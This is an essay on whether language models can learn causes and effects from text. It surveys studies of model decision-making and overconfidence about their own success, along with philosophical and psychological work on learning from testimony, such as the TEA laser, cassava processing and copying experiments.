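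A model can also go wrong by predicting that its own later actions will resemble those of an average author. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the records come from people who chose at random, only a quarter of those who started with a diamond went on to win, so two thirds of the recorded winners started with a heart. A model that imitates the winners will also start with a heart two thirds of the time, even though it would always have won by starting with a diamond, because it would then have played the other two.

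Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. Its odds of starting with a diamond double with each round, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, and so on. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, and saw improvements in small networks trained on simple games. Reinforcement learning could help language models in the same way, since it also trains them on the results of their own actions.

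### Stating a policy and following it

Even when a model has the right information, it may not use it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues gave Gemma2, a family of Google models from 2024, a set of buttons that paid out different random amounts. A standard method adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with a larger bonus for buttons pressed less often, and picks the button with the highest total. The 27-billion-parameter model had to write out this method, calculate the totals and then choose. Its calculations identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But in those cases it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

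The method appears in many textbooks, so the model could have learned it from text. Training on text may also explain some of the bad choices. When one button dominated the history, the 2-billion-parameter model chose it up to 96 percent of the time, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to pretraining. A model that continues repeated patterns will often predict text well but choose buttons badly.

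Reinforcement learning raised the share of the ten buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 percentage points. Training it to imitate 32,000 recorded games played by the standard method worked better, and the model then performed about as well as the method itself. The model could therefore learn the policy from records of another agent's actions, without any rewards for its own attempts. These records had an advantage over most forum posts because each game's payout history contained everything the method needed to choose a button.

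*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that models also fail because they can't reliably make random choices, even when they know the right probabilities. This could matter in games where a predictable player loses, but not here, because the method calls for one particular button. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple way around such failures. Models can often write a correct algorithm that they fail to carry out step by step, so the system can run it as an ordinary program.

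Newer models that reason before acting do better in some settings. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models that correctly judge that a tool is needed go on to use it. For one large Qwen3 model, right judgment with wrong action was 42.58 percentage points more common than wrong judgment with right action. For the version trained to reason first, the difference was 1.96 points. The two versions differed in their later training, which probably explains the improvement, either directly or by getting the model to write out its reasoning.

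In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller improvement in a model navigating a maze. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves, then calculated how much value each move lost, judged by those beliefs and preferences. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268. These figures are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2 percent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 percent after, while guessing among four directions would get 25 percent.

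Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested four recent models on a longer task. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and had to write down its view of the situation with every order. Six kinds of hidden problem could arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. The skill score is 0 if the model's costs matched those of a fixed ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 if they matched those of a program that calculates the probability of each problem from the same weekly information.

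| Model | Problems named (%) | Skill score | Runs cheaper than the fixed rule (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 28 |

The models noticed problems about equally well but responded very differently. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported that the port was congested, then stopped ordering by sea because it had 104 units on the way, even though those units were held up by the congestion. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reacted to a two-week canal closure with so many orders and fees that the costs continued long after the canal reopened.

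Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly at acting, not at understanding the situation. But choosing the best order requires knowing how long congestion usually lasts, as well as identifying the problem. The comparison program had the exact probabilities, while the models had only a description in words, so missing knowledge may explain some of the gap. The weekly figures were newly generated, so no model could have memorised them, but all four models had later training as well as pretraining, and the test can't separate their effects.

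### Forecasting one's own success

To decide whether to attempt a task, a model needs to know how likely it is to succeed, as well as what others achieved. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. Another copy of the same model then inspected each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, which succeeded 35 percent of the time. It was 77 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded 22 percent of the time, and 61 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded 27 percent of the time. When Gemini judged the tasks before any attempt, its average estimate was 99 percent.

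Since OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, some of the rejected patches may have been correct. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if GPT-5.2 Codex failed every broken task, it solved only about half of the others. Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the request didn't make it better at telling them apart.

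This overconfidence may come from the training text, since public repositories leave out many failed patches. Later training may also have rewarded confident answers. Comparing base models with their later versions would help decide between these explanations, but Kaddour and colleagues did not make that comparison.

Some models make better decisions after seeing the results of earlier ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Each model could complete about half of its contracts and could see how its earlier attempts had turned out. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and made almost nothing.

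Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved by becoming more cautious, not by getting better at predicting which tasks it could do. Unlike in the button test, all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but those estimates remained overconfident. Pretraining can't explain the change over the nine contracts, because the information about results came from the prompt, but it could have taught the models how to use such information.

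Some models can barely predict at the outset whether they will complete a task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* tested a small Qwen2.5 model on simulated household tasks, and the model completed about a fifth of them. In one check, where the model always gave its most probable answer, it put its chance of success at exactly 50 percent before each of 64 tasks. As a remedy, the paper investigates training agents on the outcomes of their own attempts.

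### Simulating actions in text

An agent could avoid some mistakes by predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reviews "text world models", which take a description of the current situation and a proposed action, then predict the resulting web page, program output or reply.

*From Word to World* (2025) found that language models can simulate an environment over long sequences of actions if they have had enough training on how it responds. Agents using these models made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites other work in which such training made simulations much more accurate and reinforcement learning improved them further. Ordinary pretraining is therefore not the main explanation for these results. However, much of the added training consists of predicting the recorded outcomes of actions,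 so the models are still learning from records of interventions, though these records are more complete than those on most web pages.

These simulations depend on which behaviour the records cover. Suppose every agent in the records made a backup before deleting a folder. A simulator trained on them might predict that anyone who deletes a folder can easily get it back. That prediction would be badly wrong for an agent that skips the backup, even though it was right for the recorded agents.

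### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* tests both what a model knows from text and what it learns from its own actions. The model proposes a machine learning experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the results before proposing the next. It can repeat this until it has used 40 hours on a single processor. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power more efficiently than human experts in this test, which compared it with the best of at least two experts on each of eight tasks.

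Published methods clearly contributed to the results. Another model classified 540 submissions and found many combinations and some modifications of existing methods, but no new components. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72 percent of them combined published methods. A model could have learned these components from text, but choosing among them also requires judgment, which it could have acquired through reinforcement learning on similar problems. The researchers note that companies may not yet be training models directly for this skill, in which case the improvement would be a by-product of general progress.

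Feedback also seems to matter. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and gave no scores during the work, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts could see the scores as they worked, and with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance.

A separate test asked models to predict an experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, on a scale where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Random variation made an error of at least 0.211 unavoidable. The best models closed about half the gap between these figures. They were given the earlier results, so this test doesn't show how much they could have predicted from reading alone.

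The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, although textbooks recommend doing so and the model could surely have explained why.

Anthropic's similarly named TASTE benchmark tests models' judgment without giving them any feedback. Models choose between two proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer is the one experienced researchers prefer. Human researchers agree with these answers only an estimated 77 percent of the time. TASTE measures agreement with experts rather than the results of the research, so a low score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model would choose worse experiments.

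### How much of the gap other agents' reports can close

One reply to these difficulties is that a corpus contains reports from many different agents. Some people diagnose a fault before restarting the server and others don't, so a model could learn a success rate for each group. It could also learn how results depend on skill, money or permissions. This works well for differences among the authors that they mention, but much less well for differences between all the authors and the model. For example, shopkeepers' reports of phoning a supplier don't show how the supplier would treat an AI agent, however many such reports the corpus contains.

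The model can discover many of these differences, whatever their source, by running a few trials of its own. If it restarts its server ten times and succeeds four times, the results favour a success rate of 41 percent over one of 83 percent by about 100 to 1. Schmied and colleagues found that their largest model came close to the standard method once it had tried every button at the start. But the contracts showed that some models learn little from their own failures. Ten restarts would also show that something was wrong, but not that the authors had checked for leaks. And an agent can't safely learn by trial and error whether it has permission to delete a customer's database.

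The third reply is that corpora now contain many accounts of what AI systems did, including studies of their overconfidence and records of their work. In NVIDIA's experiment with code, agent sessions produced most of the improvement in software repair. Such records are closer to a new model's situation than human engineers' writing is, because the agents had similar tools and often similar weaknesses.

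A model can't be tested before it exists, so the test results it reads during pretraining describe its predecessors. These results go out of date quickly. By the measure in *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 is about 85 times as efficient at choosing experiments as GPT-4 was in 2023. A new model that took an accurate report about GPT-4 as a description of itself would greatly underestimate its own abilities. To use the report well, it would have to know which model it is and how much has changed since GPT-4. The most direct evidence of that is a record of its own recent attempts.

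## How people learn causes and effects from other people

The argument that a model can learn causes by reading, as people learn science from books, depends on how much people learn this way and whether doing so relies on something a model lacks.

Graham's *Transferring Knowledge* starts from the premise that people know most of what they know because they accept the word of others. Philosophers usually support this with examples, since what a person knows is hard to count. An adult who lists causes and effects will have learned almost all of them from other people, for example that smoking causes cancer, yeast makes dough rise and the moon causes tides. But on an ordinary morning the same adult relies mostly on things learned first-hand, such as how far to turn the shower tap or how hard to push a sticking door. The premise is therefore plausible for causes that people can state, and less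 so for those they deal with by habit. Psychological research hasn't established how much people learn in each way. As *Children's developing capacity to calibrate the verbal testimony of others* points out, much of the research on how children learn causes has studied what they see and do for themselves.

### What children accept on trust

Children believe in germs without having seen one. The psychologists Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig have argued that children learn about many such hidden things from what adults tell them. When asked why they believe in germs, children tend to mention what germs do, such as making people ill, rather than who told them. They also believe in the tooth fairy because of what adults tell them, but they tend to be less sure that she exists, possibly because adults mention germs in passing, while telling a child to wash, but make a point of saying that they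 believe in fairies.

Words also seem to help very young children turn a prediction into an action. In one experiment, two-year-olds watched a block slide into a base and set off a toy connected to it. They came to expect the toy to light up, but they didn't try pushing the block into the base themselves. They did better when a person had moved the block, or when the experimenter described the events in causal language. The children had learned something about P(y | x) by watching, but they needed to see a person act or hear a causal sentence before they used it as a guide to P(y | do(x)). This is some evidence that language can connect the two, but these children had been handling objects for two years, which may be how they knew what the causal words meant.

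Slightly older children weigh what they hear against what they see. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues (2015) showed four-year-olds a machine and two blocks. An adult said that one block was better at activating the machine, and either claimed to know this or admitted to guessing. The children then saw the other block work more often. They were more willing to go against the adult's choice if she had said she was guessing.

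*When does the majority rule* (2023) reviews studies in which children used speakers' past accuracy to decide whom to trust. In other studies it reviews, children were surprisingly unselective. For instance, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box often copy steps that plainly do nothing to open it.

### Whether trust needs independent grounds

In *Of Miracles*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what other people report. He thought people should weigh such evidence the way they weigh experiments. A hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave the outcome doubtful, while a hundred against one make it fairly certain.

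Philosophers call the modern version of this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in reports to perception, memory and inference. Its central condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, is that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a report reliable, and that those reasons must not rest on other people's reports. C. A. J. Coady objected that hardly anyone could meet this condition for reports in general. If I ask Bill about something Alice said about medicine, I need some reason to trust Bill. I could check the facts myself, but I have time to check only a tiny share of them.

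Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that nobody can justify trust in reports as a whole, but argues that a hearer only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular occasion, such as a friend's record of being right about similar things. Her opponents hold that people may believe what they hear unless something counts against it. She calls this view "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", although she accepts that infants trust without grounds and could not otherwise learn a language. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, disagrees with her, citing research on lie detection which implies that people who monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do no better than people who trust blindly. This research is evidence against judging speakers by their manner, but weaker evidence against checking their past accuracy.

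During pretraining, a model is always in the position Coady described, because it can check a text only against other texts. Under the strict reductionist standard, it would have no justified beliefs about causes, but most people would also have almost no knowledge of history or medicine. Anyone who rejects that standard for people therefore needs a further reason to apply it to models.

Comparing texts can also reveal more than the circle of Alice and Bill suggests. Suppose two writers answer many questions, each with ten possible answers. Each writer is right in a share p of cases, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. Then:

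P(they agree) = p² + (1 − p)²/9

Two writers who guess agree 10 percent of the time, and two who are each right 80 percent of the time agree 64 percent of the time. A reader who finds 64 percent agreement can therefore work out how accurate the writers are without knowing the correct answers. The method fails if the writers copy each other or share a mistake, as they did in Murcia. The texts may not show that this has happened, but a person who suspects it can sometimes go and look.

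### Passing on what the speaker doesn't know

Jennifer Lackey argues that people can pass on knowledge they don't have themselves. Her best known example, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, is a teacher called Stella. Stella believes in creationism as a matter of faith, but thinks she should teach whatever the evidence best supports. She consults reliable books and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from her, although she doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

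One reply is that somebody earlier in the chain knew it, such as the scientists who wrote the books. Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which nobody did. A religious physicist observes a particle whose existence would refute part of his faith. Two equally religious referees repeat the experiment and approve the paper, and Stella teaches the result. None of the four believes it, yet her students appear to learn that the particle exists. Lackey argues that the students learn because Stella's words are reliable, whatever she believes.

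The philosopher Horvath considers a weaker rule, that the first speaker must have access to some source other than testimony. The physicist meets it because he has the measurements. Horvath thinks even this rule has exceptions, but something like it seems right for causal claims, as the example of worlds A and B showed. Lackey's view also implies that people could gain knowledge from a language model that believes nothing, provided its words were reliable.

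A practice can preserve causal information that none of the people who passed it on ever knew. Bitter cassava, a root crop, releases cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon take several days to make it safe. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid, and leave the rest for two more days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate illness, but would leave enough cyanide to cause harm over many years. A cook who skipped the extra steps would save hours of work each day and notice nothing wrong. The Portuguese took cassava to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without these methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning remains a health problem in parts of Africa.

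The cooks followed their long procedure for much the same reason that the people of Murcia held their processions. Their predecessors had done it, and things had usually turned out well. Just one of the two practices works, but a reader who had only the practitioners' accounts would have trouble telling which. The reader would need outside evidence, such as a chemical analysis or a comparison with people who left the steps out.

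### Better wheels without better theories

Henrich's explanation of such practices is that people copy what successful neighbours do, so useful changes accumulate even if nobody understands them. An experiment tested this idea with French university students, who worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving four weights along its spokes. Students passed the settings and speeds of their last two attempts to the next student in the chain, and earned more if that student did well.

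On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour and the fifth students averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students scored 4.60 on average and the fifth scored 4.47, so the students' understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

In 14 more chains, students could also write down a theory for their successor. The wheels improved about as fast as before, and understanding again barely changed. A wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and on whether they balance. Of the 56 inherited theories, six covered both properties, 32 covered one, and 18 covered neither. Students who inherited a theory about one property understood that property better than students without a theory, but understood the other worse.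 They had mostly built wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to see the other property's effect.

This experiment tested how well students learn from very good records of interventions. Every setting was a deliberate choice, a clock measured every outcome, and the rules fixed which attempts each student reported, so nobody could leave out failures. Two such records and a few attempts of their own were enough for students to make progress. The written explanations added little because most were wrong or incomplete. Explanations helped a network a great deal in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, but those experimenters had made sure the explanations were correct.

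The students did have some understanding. Morin, a critic quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, points out that they avoided settings that would have reduced both acceleration and speed. Learners "do not tinker at random", he says. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, accepts that intelligence plays some part but still thinks the evidence favours accumulated copying.

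People often overestimate how well they understand the way things work. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked adults to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After trying to write out, step by step, how each device worked, the adults lowered their ratings. People overestimated their knowledge of procedures, such as how to cook a dish, much less. So a person can know quite accurately what to do and what will happen as a result, but wrongly believe they know why. A model that gives correct advice but explains it poorly may have the same kind of knowledge.

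### What the laser papers left out

Even experts sometimes cannot learn a technique from written reports alone. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed physicists at seven British and five North American laboratories about the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The equipment cost at most about £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one using only written sources, although there was a considerable literature and several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited a laboratory with a working laser, telephoned its staff or hired someone from it.

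Some authors had left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other omissions were accidental, because the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laser's success turned out to depend on the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant. Another design came with equations for the shape of the electrodes, and laboratories were given the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape, and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

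Collins (2001) later sorted the knowledge missing from such articles into five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*. The last column of the table, which is not from Collins, addresses whether fuller records could supply that knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the article lacks it | Could fuller records supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The author holds it back, or the journal has no space | Yes |
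| Mismatched salience | The author doesn't realise that readers need it | Often, if several laboratories describe the same work |
| Ostensive | Readers need to see or feel it | Perhaps partly, on video |
| Unrecognised | The expert does it without knowing that it matters | Only after someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognised | People do it without knowing how | Sometimes |

Collins's example of the last kind is the ability to form acceptable sentences in one's native language, which he thought people could acquire only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models learned to do this from text, without anyone writing down all the rules. This was possible because the skill produces sentences, and the corpus contains trillions of words of them. Physicists' skill at hanging a crystal from a thread leaves much less trace in their articles.

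Lack of that skill delayed Western physicists for years. A group at Moscow State University had reported for about two decades that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when struck, but Western laboratories couldn't reproduce the measurement. In 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week working with them in Glasgow. They still couldn't reproduce it, but they had become convinced that the Russian results were right. The leader of the Glasgow team explained that when the visitor said a change would make things worse, they tried it and it did. Fricker asks for this kind of evidence, and the articles could not have provided it. The team finally succeeded in June 1999, during another visit, and one member later repeated the measurement in California with no Russian present.

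### Differences of kind and of degree

The table compares the way people learn causes from others with what a model does during pretraining.

| | People | A model in pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | From infancy | Never | Kind |
| Expectations about causes | Partly inborn, according to Pearl | All from training | Kind at first, later degree |
| Choice of informants | By past accuracy, confidence and reputation | By cues in the text | Degree |
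| Asking the informant | Often possible | Impossible | Kind |
| Checking a claim | Sometimes, by trying it | Only against other text | Kind |
| Amount of reading | About a billion words in a lifetime, for a keen reader | Trillions of words | Degree |

A difference of kind can matter very little for a particular question. Nobody learns whether a drug causes a rash by handling spoons and blocks. Early experience of handling objects probably matters most for tasks like the laser, where the instructions are written for readers who have hands and have used tools.

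Developmental psychologists agree with Pearl that people start with something inborn, such as core concepts that shape how children interpret evidence. This makes people different from models at the beginning of training, but the difference shrinks. By the time a model reads about a new antibiotic, it has read about hundreds of others and has many expectations about what antibiotics do. Those expectations may still be worse than the ones people are born with, because evolution tested people's expectations against the world, while training tests a model's against text.

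Models resemble children fairly closely in how they choose informants. They can learn, at least to a small extent, to rely more on a source that other texts support. Developers also make some of these choices for them by filtering the corpus, much as parents and schools do when they decide what a child reads.

Being able to question the author matters most when author and reader have different ideas of what is worth mentioning. When an American laboratory set out to build a TEA laser from an unusually detailed article, it first telephoned the authors to ask about the tolerances. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. A model in pretraining can't question an author, but neither can a person reading a book by someone who has died. Once a model is in use, it can ask its user questions, search the web or run a program. It can also check claims, as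 far as its tools allow, so these limitations apply to pretraining and not to language models in general.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for three hours a day will read about 1.15 billion words in 70 years, or roughly 1.5 billion tokens. The corpus for Olmo 3 is about 4,000 times as long. The extra text can supply details that only some authors leave out, but not those that everybody leaves out. If people learn so much from so little text, the things they do besides reading probably make their reading more effective.

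### Imitation and innovation

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, one of Bridgers's co-authors, thinks these differences amount to a different kind of ability. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy compare language models to writing, printing and libraries. These technologies pass on what people already know, and they can be extremely useful without adding to it. Children imitate too, but they also explore the world and discover causes that nobody has told them about.

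To test this, the researchers gave children, adults and language models problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a teapot with a round base, or a stove. Most children and adults picked the teapot. The language models did less well, although the best came fairly close to the children. In another task, children experimented with a machine that lit up for certain objects and worked out the rule behind it. Language models given written records of such trials struggled to find it.

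The circle problem is weak evidence for a limit on what text can teach. Books describe the shapes of teapots, so a reader has the facts needed to solve the problem. The models' scores also differed widely, although all had learned from large amounts of text. The machine is a better test because its rule was new. But working out a rule from written evidence requires inference, and later models have become much better at causal inference from stated premises. The children also chose their own trials, while the models received trials that other people had chosen.

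Imitation and discovery are also harder to separate than the comparison with libraries suggests. The network that Lampinen and colleagues trained to copy an expert's experiments could then find causes in new systems. In the TasteVal test, models also used their experiments to learn things they had not read.

In both cases a program acted and observed the results. This supports Gopnik's view that finding new causes requires contact with the world. It also shows that a system can learn much of the skill of finding them from records of other people's work. A model that had read only the cassava cooks' accounts might repeat the procedure perfectly but have no way to find out which steps remove the cyanide. With a laboratory, it could leave out one step at a time and measure how much cyanide remained.
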